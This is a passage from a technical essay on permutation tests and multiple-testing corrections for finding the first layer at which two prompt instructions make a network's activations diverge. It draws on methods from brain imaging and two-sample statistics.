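where $W$ is the variance between wordings and $U$ is the variance of the difference between photographs, ignoring any interaction between the two. If $W$ and $U$ are both 1, then 20,000 photographs with one wording per instruction give an error of 2.00, after 40,000 runs of the network. Twenty photographs with five wordings per instruction give 0.45, after 200 runs.

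## How does a permutation test decide that one layer differs?

Suppose that the gap between the counting and lighting instructions at layer 14 is 0.025, with five wordings of each. Some of that may be luck, since any two groups of five wordings differ a little even if all ten ask for the same thing. A permutation test shows how large such accidental gaps tend to be. One pools the ten wordings, deals them into two new groups of five without regard to the task, and recomputes the gap. After $K$ random deals, with $t$ the original gap and $t^{(k)}$ the gap from deal $k$,

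$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : t^{(k)} \ge t\}}{K + 1}$$

If 30 of 999 shuffled gaps are at least 0.025, p is (30 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.031. The added 1s count the original grouping as one more shuffle. *Persistent Homology as a Morphological Signature of Fibrin Networks* (2026) points out that this is needed only for random shuffles, because a complete list of possible groupings already contains the original.

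The test assumes that the labels are exchangeable, meaning that relabelling would not change the probability of the data. If they are, the original gap is equally likely to take any rank among the $K + 1$ values (ties only make the test more conservative), so it lands in the top 5% at most 5% of the time. This argument works for any statistic and, as *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) notes, at every sample size. But each way of shuffling requires a different exchangeability assumption, so the choice of what to shuffle determines the null hypothesis.

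### Shuffling which image goes with which

One permutation test breaks up the pairs of activations that belong to the same photograph. The activations under the counting instruction form a table $X$, with one row per photograph, and those under the lighting instruction form a table $Y$. The test shuffles the rows of $Y$, so that photograph 1 under "count the people" is paired with, for example, photograph 17 under "describe the lighting", and then recomputes a similarity such as CKA. The null hypothesis is that the two sets of activations are unrelated.

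*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* uses this shuffle to compare different networks. The hypothesis is that networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow, even between vision and language models. Earlier evidence for it came from raw similarity scores, which can rise with network size for two other reasons.

The first reason is width. For two unrelated tables with $n$ rows, widths $d_x$ and $d_y$, and uncorrelated columns of variance 1, the squared entries of the sample cross-covariance matrix add up on average to

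$$\frac{d_x d_y}{n - 1}$$

This sum is the numerator of CKA, up to a constant, so unrelated representations have a positive CKA that grows with $d/n$. If both tables have width $d$, the ordinary CKA estimate is roughly $d/(n + d)$. With 200 photographs and 4,096 dimensions, two tables of pure noise have a CKA of about 0.95. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which lowers this baseline. Measures based on nearest neighbours have a much smaller baseline. Unrelated tables are expected to share a fraction $k/(n-1)$ of their neighbours, or about 1% for the 10 nearest neighbours among 1,024 items.

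Depth also inflates similarity scores, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two 36-layer networks have 1,296 layer pairs, so the best match scores higher than a typical pair even when all the similarities are due to chance.

The remedy is to measure each score against its own shuffled values. Let $\tau_\alpha$ be the score at position $\lceil (1-\alpha)(K+1) \rceil$ when the observed score and the $K$ shuffled scores stand in increasing order. With $K = 200$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, that is the 191st of 201. The calibrated score is

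$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s_{\mathrm{obs}} - \tau_\alpha}{s_{\max} - \tau_\alpha},\ 0\right)$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the highest possible score, usually 1. An observed CKA of 0.97 with a threshold of 0.955 becomes 0.33. If the two representations are unrelated and the rows are exchangeable, the probability of a calibrated score above zero is at most $\alpha$, whatever the similarity measure. For a best match over many layers, one recomputes the best match after each shuffle.

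The calibration changed the conclusion for some measures. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85.

This test does not help to locate a divergence between two instructions. Both tables describe the same photographs, so they are almost certainly related at every layer, and the test will reject its null hypothesis at every layer even though the conditions differ at many of them. In the common-shift example from the first section, the instruction moved every activation, yet CKA was exactly 1.

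The claim that two things are related is weak, as a check in *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) shows. One model described images in words, and another drew new images from the descriptions. Each new image was much more similar to its original than to 100 randomly chosen images, although fine details varied. The comparison establishes that the descriptions preserved a lot, but not that each new image was the same as its original.

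Looking for the first layer where the test fails to reject doesn't work either, because the conditions could have diverged long before the relationship between them became undetectable.

### Swapping the labels within each image

The test swaps condition labels only between the two activations for the same photograph. Under the null hypothesis, the conditions are interchangeable, so the activation under the counting instruction could just as well have been the one under the lighting instruction.

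Brain researchers use a version of this test called a sign-flip test. In *Dynamics of scene representations in the human brain*, Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016) recorded magnetic fields from the brains of 15 people looking at 48 indoor scenes. To find when brain activity began to distinguish small rooms from large ones, they measured how much easier it was to tell apart two scenes of different sizes than two of the same size. This gave a difference for each person at each moment. If size didn't matter, that difference would be as likely to be negative as positive, so they multiplied each person's whole time course by +1 or −1 at random, and repeated this 1,000 times.

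In a network, photographs can take the place of people and layers the place of moments. At layer $l$, the test has four steps:

1. For each photograph, compute the difference vector $\Delta_i = h_l(x_i, c_1) - h_l(x_i, c_2)$.
2. Compute the squared length of the mean difference, $T = \big\lVert \frac{1}{N} \sum_i \Delta_i \big\rVert^2$.
3. Toss a coin for each photograph. On tails, swap its two labels, which turns $\Delta_i$ into $-\Delta_i$. Then recompute $T$.
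4. Repeat step 3 many times and compute p from the formula above.

For example, suppose four photographs have the two-dimensional difference vectors (3, 1), (2, −1), (3, 0) and (2, 1). Their mean is (2.5, 0.25), so $T$ is 6.31. There are 16 patterns of signs, but reversing every sign leaves $T$ unchanged, so they form eight pairs. The other seven pairs give $T$ values of 2.81, 2.31, 1.06, 1.06, 0.56, 0.31 and 0.06. The observed value is the largest of the eight, so p is 1/8, or 0.125. This is the smallest p-value possible with four photographs, however consistent the differences are. With six photographs, the smallest is 1/32, or 0.031.

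Cichy and colleagues flipped whole time courses, and it makes sense to treat layers the same way, using one coin toss per photograph for every layer. This preserves the dependence between neighbouring layers, which matters when correcting for tests at many layers.

As in the previous section, if each instruction has a single wording, rejecting the null hypothesis supports a conclusion only about new photographs paired with the same two sentences.

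### Where swapping the labels has no power

The mean cosine distance between conditions seems a natural statistic because it is what the depth curve shows, but it makes this test useless. The distance from $a$ to $b$ equals the distance from $b$ to $a$, so swapping the labels of a photograph changes nothing. Every shuffled value ties with the observed one, and

$$p = \frac{1 + K}{K + 1} = 1$$

whether the distance is 0.001 or 0.9. The same happens with Euclidean distance or any other per-image measure that ignores the order of the two conditions. A researcher who runs this test at every layer will find no divergence anywhere.

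The squared length of the mean difference does change when labels are swapped, but it can miss a difference that points in a new direction for each image. The counting instruction might, for example, bring out where the people are, which varies from one photograph to the next. With signs $s_i$,

$$\Big\lVert \sum_i s_i \Delta_i \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_i \lVert \Delta_i \rVert^2 + 2 \sum_{i<j} s_i s_j \langle \Delta_i, \Delta_j \rangle$$

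Only the last term depends on the signs. If the difference vectors are all at right angles to one another, that term is zero, so $T$ is the same for every pattern of signs and p is again 1, however long the vectors are. Exact right angles are a special case, but randomly chosen directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles.

Using several wordings of each instruction solves both problems. We can then estimate the squared difference between the instructions for each photograph and average the estimates, which is how the gap is calculated. Squared lengths don't cancel, so the differences don't need to point in the same direction. Moving wordings between the two groups also changes the gap, because some between-condition pairs become within-condition pairs.

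### Statistics that use several wordings

Testing whether two groups of observations come from the same distribution is known in statistics as the two-sample problem. The three methods below were developed for this problem and also work with activations from several wordings.

**Maximum mean discrepancy.** Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, look for the function whose average differs most between the two groups. For a class of functions $\mathcal{F}$,

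$$\mathrm{MMD} = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \big( E[f(a)] - E[f(b)] \big)$$

If $\mathcal{F}$ contains every possible function, some function will separate any two finite samples, so the class has to be limited. Gretton and colleagues limit it through a kernel $\kappa$, a formula for the similarity of two vectors. The search then has an exact solution, and with $n$ wordings per condition an unbiased estimate of the squared discrepancy is

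$$\frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} \kappa(a_i, a_k) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} \kappa(b_i, b_k) - \frac{2}{n^2} \sum_{i,j} \kappa(a_i, b_j)$$

If the kernel is the ordinary inner product, this is the cross-validated distance from the previous section, which responds only to a difference in means. A polynomial kernel of degree two also picks up differences in variance, but not in kurtosis, the heaviness of a distribution's tails. The Gaussian kernel

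$$\kappa(a, b) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert a - b \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

can detect any difference between two distributions, given enough data.

The width $\sigma$ has a large effect. If $\sigma$ is much larger than all the distances, the estimate is close to the gap in squared Euclidean distance divided by $\sigma^2$, so the test mostly compares means. If $\sigma$ is much smaller, every term is close to zero. A common choice is the median distance among all ten wordings, which doesn't depend on their labels. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) warns that values from different kernels are not comparable. Using a new $\sigma$ at each layer therefore makes the height of the depth curve hard to interpret, although the p-value at each layer remains valid.

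**A classifier's held-out accuracy.** If the two conditions produce the same distribution of activations, no classifier can tell them apart on new data better than chance. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, turn this into a test:

1. Label the activations from one condition 0 and those from the other 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a test set.
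3. Train a classifier on the training set.
4. Record its accuracy on the test set.
5. Compare that accuracy with its distribution under the null hypothesis.

With $n_{\mathrm{te}}$ independent test items, the number of correct answers under the null hypothesis follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $n_{\mathrm{te}}$ coin tosses. If the classifier's true accuracy is $\tfrac12 + \epsilon$, the probability of detecting the difference is about

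$$\Phi\left(\frac{\epsilon \sqrt{n_{\mathrm{te}}} - \tfrac12 \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\tfrac14 - \epsilon^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a true accuracy of 60% and $\alpha = 0.05$, this is 64% with 100 test items and 99% with 400. But each item in the test set is one fewer for training, and a flexible classifier may need many training items to reach 60%.

For instructions, the test set must contain wordings that the classifier hasn't seen. If it trains and tests on the same ten wordings with different photographs, it can learn to recognize the words. Even with new wordings, the binomial distribution is wrong. Suppose the test set has 400 items, made by pairing each of 200 photographs with the same two new wordings, one for each instruction. If the classifier's answer depends only on the wording, all 200 items with the same wording get the same answer.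 The classifier then only has to get two wordings right to reach 100% accuracy, which can happen by chance about one time in four. The binomial distribution would give a probability of $2^{-400}$.

A permutation test that shuffles wordings avoids this mistake. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) recommends shuffling the labels before training and retraining the classifier each time. According to *Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference* (2026), it is also valid to train once and shuffle only the held-out scores, even if the trained model is poor, as long as the held-out data are independent of the training data. Training once takes much less compute, but it leaves fewer wordings to shuffle, which is a problem when there are few to begin with. If three wordings per instruction go into training and two into testing, there are only six ways to relabel the four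 test wordings, so p can't be below 1/6. With retraining, all ten wordings are shuffled. Averaging the accuracy over many splits, as *The Classification Permutation Test* (2016) does, makes the result depend less on any one split.

A classifier can find a small but consistent difference in a few dimensions, even if large irrelevant variation in the other dimensions would hide it from a distance measure. For the same reason, high accuracy doesn't mean that the activations have moved far.

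**PERMANOVA.** Anderson (2001), in *A new method for non-parametric multivariate analysis of variance*, developed a test for ecologists, who often compare sites by how much their species differ. It needs only a table of distances $d_{ij}$ between observations. *Flagging Batch Shift in Flow Cytometry using Jeffreys Divergence between Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) notes that the distances don't have to be Euclidean. With $N$ observations in $g$ groups of sizes $n_1, \dots, n_g$, it gives the formulas as

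$$SS_T = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2, \qquad SS_W = \sum_{m=1}^{g} \frac{1}{n_m} \sum_{\substack{i<j \\ i,\,j \,\in\, \text{group } m}} d_{ij}^2$$

$$F = \frac{(SS_T - SS_W)/(g-1)}{SS_W/(N-g)}$$

$SS_T$ measures the total variation and $SS_W$ the variation within groups. The pseudo-F statistic $F$ is therefore large when observations in different groups are further apart than those in the same group. One then reassigns the group labels at random, keeping the distances fixed, and recomputes $F$.

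PERMANOVA accepts any distance, so it can also test for a change in geometry. Each wording gives one matrix of dissimilarities between the photographs, and the distance between two wordings can be one minus the rank correlation of their matrices. Shuffling the instruction labels on the ten matrices then tests whether the photographs are arranged differently under the two instructions.

With equal group sizes, PERMANOVA is the same test as the gap in squared distance. For one photograph and five wordings per instruction, let $S$ be the sum of all 45 squared distances and $W$ the sum of the 20 within-condition ones. Then

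$$G = \frac{S - W}{25} - \frac{W}{20}, \qquad F = \frac{4S}{W} - 8$$

Relabelling changes $W$ but not $S$, and both statistics fall as $W$ rises. They therefore rank the relabellings in the same order and give the same p-value. This also holds for several photographs if one sums the squared distances over all of them before calculating $F$. Maximum mean discrepancy with the inner product as kernel is a third form of the same test, since it equals the gap in squared Euclidean distance.

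### Different averages or different spreads?

Descriptions of PERMANOVA differ on its null hypothesis. *Persistent Homology as a Morphological Signature of Fibrin Networks* gives it as equal group centres, while *Effect-Size Estimation and Confounding-Aware Permutations for PERMANOVA* (2026) gives it as equal distributions under the chosen distance. The permutation argument supports only the second, because labels aren't exchangeable if one group is more spread out than the other, even when both have the same centre.

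How much this matters depends on the group sizes. Suppose two groups have the same centre, one with 5 observations and variance 4 and the other with 20 observations and variance 1. The expected numerator of $F$ is

$$\frac{20 \cdot 4 + 5 \cdot 1}{25} = 3.4$$

and the expected denominator is

$$\frac{4 \cdot 4 + 19 \cdot 1}{23} = 1.5$$

so $F$ tends to be above 2 when it should be about 1. If the larger group is the more spread out, the figures are 1.6 and 3.5, and the test becomes too cautious. With equal group sizes, the expected numerator and denominator are the same whatever the spreads are. Using the same number of wordings for each instruction therefore removes most of the problem, although small samples can still produce somewhat too many false positives.

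In *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* (2026), Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues ran PERMANOVA at 63 points in Gemma-3-27B, covering the input and output of each of its 62 layers. They compared 51 short descriptions of depression symptoms in three groups: 24 about the body, 19 about mood and 8 about suicidality. At each layer they also ran PERMDISP, a permutation test for differences in spread. From the layers where it found none (p above 0.05), they chose the one with the highest pseudo-F, using eight different distances.

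Pseudo-F peaked at layer 21 for three of the distances and between layers 35 and 40 for the other five. PERMANOVA gave p-values of 0.0016 or less at all the chosen layers, so significance alone wasn't enough to choose between them. The highest pseudo-F marks where the groups are most separate, which may be well after they first diverge. With only eight descriptions in one group, PERMDISP could also easily miss a real difference in spread.

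A permutation test can show that labels matter, but not why. In a pilot experiment by Zhu and colleagues, texts from one of six clinical sources formed a separate cluster because that source used bullet points, so the researchers had a language model rewrite every text in the same style. Similarly, if the lighting instructions are longer than the counting instructions, length alone may lead to a rejection.

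### What counts as one observation?

A permutation test must shuffle units that are exchangeable under the null hypothesis. With ten wordings and 20 photographs, each relabelling must give a wording the same label in every photograph. If "how many people are there?" moves the activations in an unusual direction for one photograph, it probably does so for all 20. Relabelling the wordings separately for each photograph gives a huge number of relabellings and potentially tiny p-values, but it assumes that a wording's quirks are unrelated from one photograph to the next.

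Tokens raise a similar problem. As Zhu and colleagues point out, the tokens of a text aren't independent samples, because each token's activation depends on the tokens before it. They therefore treated each text as one observation. The same applies to the image tokens of a photograph. If any two of $m$ tokens have correlation $\rho$, their average is as precise as the average of

$$\frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

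independent ones. With 2,305 image tokens, the average for Qwen3-VL-8B, and a correlation of only 0.05, that is about 20 tokens. A test that treated all 2,305 as independent would underestimate the standard error by a factor of 11. For a single number measured at each token, such as the activation in one dimension, a nominal 5% test would then reject a true null hypothesis about 86% of the time. In a sign-flip test over photographs, one can avoid this by averaging over the tokens first or by giving all the tokens of a photograph the same sign.

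Distances also depend on one another when they share an item. A dissimilarity matrix for 48 photographs has 1,128 distinct entries, and each photograph appears in 47 of them. If one photograph is unusually dark, all 47 of its entries may be large. To test whether two matrices were related, Cichy and colleagues shuffled the columns of one matrix and reordered its rows to match, which keeps each photograph's distances together.

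Shuffling the entries individually can create matrices that no set of photographs could produce. Suppose four photographs lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 2 and 10, so the six distances between them are 1, 2, 10, 1, 9 and 8. A shuffle of the entries could put photographs 1 and 2 a distance of 10 apart, but each a distance of 1 from photograph 3. Comparing real data with impossible arrangements makes the p-value invalid. Six entries can also be ordered in 720 ways but four photographs in only 24, so shuffling entries makes the data seem more informative than they are.

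### How small can the p-value get?

A permutation test can't give a p-value smaller than one divided by the number of distinct relabellings. With three wordings per instruction, there are $\binom{6}{3} = 20$ ways to choose which three carry the label "counting". But swapping the two labels doesn't change the gap or the other statistics above, so the 20 choices form 10 pairs with equal values. Even if the original grouping gives the largest gap, p is 0.1.

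| Wordings per instruction | Ways to assign the labels | Distinct splits | Smallest p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 70 | 35 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 126 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 924 | 462 | 0.002 |

With three wordings per instruction, the test can therefore never reach significance at the 0.05 level, however large the gap and however many photographs the study uses. Drawing 10,000 random relabellings doesn't help, because about one in ten will reproduce the original split. Five wordings are enough to test a single layer, but correcting for tests at many layers may require more.

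Predicting the direction of a difference can lower the smallest possible p-value. Suppose a researcher has trained a separate classifier to detect numbers in activations and predicts that its score will be higher under the counting instruction. Swapping the two labels reverses the sign of the difference in scores, so all 20 or 252 assignments count separately, and the smallest possible p-values are 0.05 and 0.004.

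Matching the wordings raises the smallest p-value the test can produce. If each counting instruction has a counterpart in the same sentence frame, the two members of a pair resemble each other, so only swaps within pairs are valid. Five pairs give $2^5 / 2 = 16$ distinct relabellings and a smallest p-value of 0.063, so a study with this design needs at least six pairs to reach 0.05.

The limit is also a quick check on published p-values. Vasilenko reported a p-value of $10^{-36}$ for 15 documents, but there are 6,435 ways to choose which eight of them describe the same agent, so a permutation test on the documents could not have given a p-value below 0.00016.

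## How do tests at many layers yield one first layer?

The simplest way to get a divergence layer from tests at every layer is to take the first layer with p below 0.05. With 32 independent tests and no real difference at any layer, this rule still gives a divergence layer with probability $1 - 0.95^{32}$, or about 0.81. When there is a real divergence, the rule often picks a layer that is too early. If the two conditions begin to differ at layer 20, the probability that at least one of the 19 earlier layers has p below 0.05 by chance is $1 - 0.95^{19}$, or about 0.62.

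### Weak and strong control

Some corrections for multiple tests keep the familywise error rate at or below 5% only when no layer differs. *The Cluster Depth Tests* (Frossard and Renaud, 2021) calls this weak control. Under strong control, the chance of any false positive stays at or below 5% whichever layers really differ.

Weak control is of little use for locating a divergence. A researcher who asks where two instructions diverge usually assumes that they diverge somewhere, and in that case weak control guarantees nothing about the remaining layers. In *Statistically comparing EEG/MEG waveforms through successive significant univariate tests*, Piai, Dahlslätt and Maris identify the error that matters for an onset as declaring a difference earlier than the first real one. This error is a false positive, so strong control also keeps its probability below 5%.

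With strong control, one can say that the conditions first differ at layer 20 or earlier. The test could have missed a small difference at an earlier layer, such as layer 17.

### Bonferroni and the maximum statistic

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so each of the 32 layers has to reach p ≤ 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. The probability of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the layers' separate false-positive probabilities, which is at most 0.05. This holds for any dependence between layers and any combination of real differences, so the control is strong. Holm's version has the same guarantee and rejects at least as many hypotheses. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/32, the next with 0.05/31 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

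Both corrections work poorly with a permutation test over wordings. With five wordings per instruction, the smallest possible p-value is 0.008, so no layer could pass. With six, it is 0.0022, which is still too high. The study would need seven, which would lower it to 1/1716, or about 0.0006.

The maximum statistic avoids this problem by comparing every layer with the largest value that chance produces anywhere in the network:

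1. Compute the gap at each layer and divide it by the standard deviation of that layer's shuffled gaps.
2. Relabel the wordings at random, using the same relabelling at all layers, and recompute the 32 values. Record only the largest.
3. Repeat step 2 many times and take the 95th percentile of the recorded maxima as the threshold.
4. Declare a difference at every layer whose original value exceeds the threshold, and report the first of these layers.

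To see why the control is strong, suppose again that the conditions differ only from layer 20 on. Relabelling the wordings doesn't change the joint distribution of the activations at layers 1 to 19, so the largest value among those layers exceeds the 95th percentile of its own shuffled maxima at most 5% of the time. The actual threshold is at least as strict, because it comes from the maximum over all 32 layers, which can't be smaller.

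Five wordings are enough for this test, because its smallest possible p-value is 1/126 = 0.008 however many layers there are. The threshold also adapts to the data. If neighbouring layers mostly repeat one another, the largest of 32 values is not much larger than the largest of a few independent ones, so the correction raises the threshold only slightly.

Step 1 puts the layers on a common scale. Without it, the layers with the longest activation vectors would tend to supply all the maxima, and the test could miss a clear difference at an early layer. Another way is to convert each value to its permutation p-value and record the smallest p-value after each relabelling, but this method can fail completely when there are few wordings. Five wordings give 126 distinct splits, and at each layer some split attains the minimum p-value of 1/126. If a different split did so at each of the 32 layers,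 about a quarter of all splits would attain the minimum somewhere, and even the strongest possible result would have a corrected p-value of about 0.25. Frossard and Renaud saw the same effect in simulations with independent noise, where the method made almost no false positives because it could hardly reject anything.

### Why all layers need the same relabelling

Shuffling the labels separately at each layer would destroy the correlation between layers. This makes a test based on the maximum statistic too strict, because it treats 32 similar layers as 32 independent chances for a large value. It makes methods that look for several significant layers in a row too lenient. Real activations produce long runs by chance because neighbouring layers share their noise, but separately shuffled layers rarely do, so an accidental run in the real data looks significant.

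*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 language models with 17 vision models on 1,024 pairs of images and texts. It scored each pair of models by its best-matching pair of layers. It calibrated this score with 500 shuffles, applying each one to every layer at once, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* did. All 204 pairs of models shared more nearest neighbours than chance would explain.

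Because this result concerns only the best match, it shows that some layer of one model resembles some layer of the other, but not which layers they are. A claim about particular layers requires comparing each layer's own score with the threshold, as in step 4 above.

### The false discovery rate

A popular alternative controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among all rejections. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure has three steps:

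1. Sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest $k$ for which the $k$th p-value is at most $0.05\,k/m$.
3. Reject the $k$ hypotheses with the smallest p-values.

Suppose that layers 20 to 32 all differ strongly and have tiny p-values. These 13 rejections relax the criterion for the other layers, so an earlier layer needs only $p \le 0.05 \times 14/32 = 0.022$. With 19 independent earlier layers, the probability that at least one passes by chance is at least 34%. Yet the false discovery rate is only 3%, because one mistake among 14 rejections is a small share. The divergence layer depends entirely on the earliest rejection, so controlling an error rate averaged over all rejections does little to prevent choosing the wrong layer.

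Benjamini and Yekutieli's version, which allows for any dependence between the tests, also divides the threshold by $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m$. For 32 layers this sum is about 4.1, and the probability of an early false positive in the example falls to about 10%. Rousselet (2024), in *Using cluster‐based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets*, quotes a brain study that chose this version because it gives a p-value at every time point. He calls the choice misguided because separate p-values don't help locate an effect if the error control is only weak.

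### Clusters of neighbouring layers

Brain researchers often use a cluster-sum test, which takes advantage of the fact that real effects usually last for several consecutive measurements. For layers, it works as follows:

1. Compute a test statistic at each layer and mark the layers where it exceeds a preset threshold, such as the value that gives p = 0.05 for a single test.
2. Join neighbouring marked layers into clusters and add up the statistics in each.
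3. Relabel the wordings, with one relabelling for all layers, form clusters again and record the largest sum, or zero if there are no clusters.
4. Repeat step 3 many times. A cluster in the original data is significant if its sum exceeds the 95th percentile of the recorded sums.

Suppose the threshold is 4 and the test finds this cluster:

| Layer | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
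| Statistic | 4.3 | 5.1 | 12.0 | 18.5 | 21.2 | 19.7 |

The sum is 80.8. If the 95th percentile of the shuffled sums is 30, the cluster is significant, but layers 20 to 23 alone add up to 71.4 and would have been significant without the other two. So the result gives no evidence about layer 18. As Frossard and Renaud state, the correct conclusion is that at least one layer in the cluster differs. All six layers share a single p-value, so the large values in the middle lower the p-value assigned to the layers at the edge.

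Clusters fairly often begin before the real difference does. A layer just before the true onset has about a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold by luck, and when it does, it joins the cluster. If neighbouring layers have similar noise, several may join at once. In a simulation by Sassenhagen and Draschkow (2019), which Rousselet describes, the cluster began before the true onset in more than 20% of runs. Early onsets were far less common in Rousselet's own simulation.

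Rousselet also simulated a case where weak control fails. Two groups differed at only the last five of 20 time points, and he counted false positives among the other 15. As the real difference grew, the familywise error rate stayed about the same for the maximum statistic but rose for the cluster-sum test and both false discovery rate procedures. The cluster-sum test's extra false positives were all at the time point next to the real effect, while those from the false discovery rate procedures were spread evenly over all 15. The even spread is worse for estimating an onset because the estimate can be far too early.

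The boundary of a cluster also depends on choices unrelated to when an effect begins. *How NOT to interpret results from a cluster-based permutation test*, in the documentation of FieldTrip, a toolbox for analysing brain recordings, says that a stricter threshold narrows the cluster and that more trials make an effect detectable earlier without making it start earlier. It advises researchers to report a difference between the conditions, not "a significant cluster" between two time points. For the same reason, it would be wrong to conclude from the example that the conditions diverge at layer 18.

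Frossard and Renaud's cluster-depth test gives each member of a cluster its own p-value. It compares the first member with the first members of clusters in relabelled data, the second with second members, and so on. If a relabelling produces several clusters, the test uses only the largest value at each position, and a further step corrects for the number of positions. In the example, chance clusters could easily begin with values like 4.3 and 5.1, so layers 18 and 19 would probably fail. Layer 20 would pass if third members as large as 12.0 are rare. Repeating the procedure from the last member backwards and keeping the larger of each member's two p-values also controls errors at the end of a cluster.

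This test has strong control if each cluster contains at most one stretch of real differences and the noise behaves the same way at every point. The second condition is doubtful for a network, because the effect of rewording changes a lot with depth. The test also discards any cluster that includes the first point, because there is no way to know how long the cluster had already lasted. This is a serious drawback when the instruction can affect activations from the first attention layer on.

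Clusters are also less necessary for layers than for brain recordings. Frossard and Renaud give an example with 600 time points on 128 channels, or 76,800 tests. With normally distributed statistics, a Bonferroni correction would raise the two-sided threshold from 1.96 standard errors to about 5.0. For 32 layers, it would raise the threshold only to 3.2, and if the layers are correlated, the maximum-statistic threshold is even lower.

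### Testing backwards from the last layer

Fixed-sequence testing needs no correction for multiple tests because their order is fixed in advance. The procedure starts at the last layer and moves back one layer at a time, testing each at the 0.05 level, until a layer shows no significant difference between the conditions. The divergence layer is the earliest layer in this unbroken run of significant results. If layers 32 down to 15 show significant differences and layer 14 does not, the divergence layer is 15, and layers 1 to 13 remain untested.

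Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Fixed Sequence Multiple Testing*, note that this procedure strongly controls the familywise error rate even though every test uses the full 0.05. Suppose the conditions differ at layers 20 to 32 but not at layer 19. Rejections at layers 32 down to 20 are correct, so the first possible false positive is at layer 19. At least 95% of the time, the test at layer 19 is not significant, and testing stops before any later false positive can occur. The probability of any false positive is therefore at most 5%, however strongly the layers depend on one another. Four wordings per instruction are enough to reach the 0.05 threshold, since the smallest p-value they can give is 0.029.

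The drawback is that a single chance failure ends the search. If each of the 13 layers that differ had a 90% chance of passing and the tests were independent, the procedure would reach layer 20 only 25% of the time and would otherwise report a later layer or none. Correlation between layers reduces this problem because layers then tend to pass or fail together.

The last layer can be a poor place to start because its vector at the last prompt token determines the first word of the answer. If both instructions lead the model to begin with "The", the conditions may look alike at that layer even though they differ greatly in the middle layers, and the search would end at once. One remedy is to choose an earlier starting layer before looking at the data. Another is to hold back part of the 0.05 so that testing can continue after a failure. *Cross-screening in observational studies that test many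 hypotheses* (2017) describes procedures that do this by testing in order at a level below 0.05. For example, one could start at layer 32 with a level of 0.04 and keep 0.01 for a second start at layer 28. In that paper's simulations, neither these procedures nor the plain fixed sequence was consistently best. Lynch and colleagues also allow a preset number of failures, but their procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the wrong error rate for a first layer.

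Researchers use the same logic in drug trials to find the lowest effective dose. *Control of Directional Errors in Fixed Sequence Multiple Testing* (2016) discusses a hypertension trial in which the three higher doses were significantly better than a placebo and the lowest was not. Researchers looking for the lowest effective dose often assume, as *An Algorithm to Estimate Monotone Normal Means* (2008) does, that a higher dose never has a smaller effect. If that is true, every dose below an ineffective one is also ineffective.

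A difference between conditions may fade and then return at a later layer. In the residual stream, a difference persists unless a later layer cancels it, but it can still shrink relative to the effect of rewording. Suppose two instructions differ at layers 5 to 8, look alike at layers 9 to 15 and differ again from layer 16 on. Testing backwards from the last layer will stop at layer 15 or slightly deeper, and will almost never reach layer 8. The error rate is still correct, but the procedure finds the start of the divergence that lasts to the end of the network. This is the first divergence only if differences never fade and return. The maximum statistic doesn't need this assumption and could detect the difference at layer 5.

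### Requiring several layers in a row

A persistence rule counts a divergence only if it holds for a set number of consecutive layers. This protects less against false positives than it would if layers were independent, because a false positive at one layer makes another at the next layer much more likely. With independent layers, the probability that three particular layers all pass by chance would be $0.05^3 = 0.000125$. A 32-layer model has 30 places where such a run could begin, so the total probability would be at most 0.4%.

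Brain researchers have had the same problem for decades. In 1991 Guthrie and Buchwald proposed comparing the longest run of significant time points with a critical length that depends on the recording's duration and how strongly neighbouring points correlate. Piai and colleagues examined 58 studies that used this method and found that only 10% reported calculating the correlation. The critical length ranged from 4 to 30 points and was most commonly 11. About a third of the studies used the method to say exactly when two conditions started or stopped differing.

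Piai and colleagues divided brain recordings from a single condition into two random halves, so that any difference was due to chance. False positives became more frequent with shorter critical lengths, longer recordings and stronger smoothing, which makes neighbouring points more alike. They conclude that even a correct critical length controls errors only when there is no effect at any time, so it does not control the probability of detecting an onset too early.

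In *One Mistake, Three Layers*, Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) tested persistence rules on depth curves from Boltz-1, a network that predicts the structure of a protein together with the molecules that bind to it. After each of the network's 48 blocks, they trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) to recognize which parts of a protein line a binding pocket. The curves show how well the probes performed at each depth, not how much two conditions differed, but the task of finding a first layer is the same.

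To see what chance alone would produce, they shuffled the pocket labels within each protein and retrained the probe after every block, keeping the same shuffle throughout. Each shuffle gave a complete depth curve, or null trajectory, with a realistic correlation between neighbouring blocks. They made 100 of these and set the threshold $\tau_\ell$ at each block to the 96th of its 100 shuffled scores in increasing order. If $M_\ell$ is the probe's real score, the onset is

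$$\ell^* = \min\{\ell : M_{\ell+j} > \tau_{\ell+j} \text{ for } j = 0, \dots, 4\}$$

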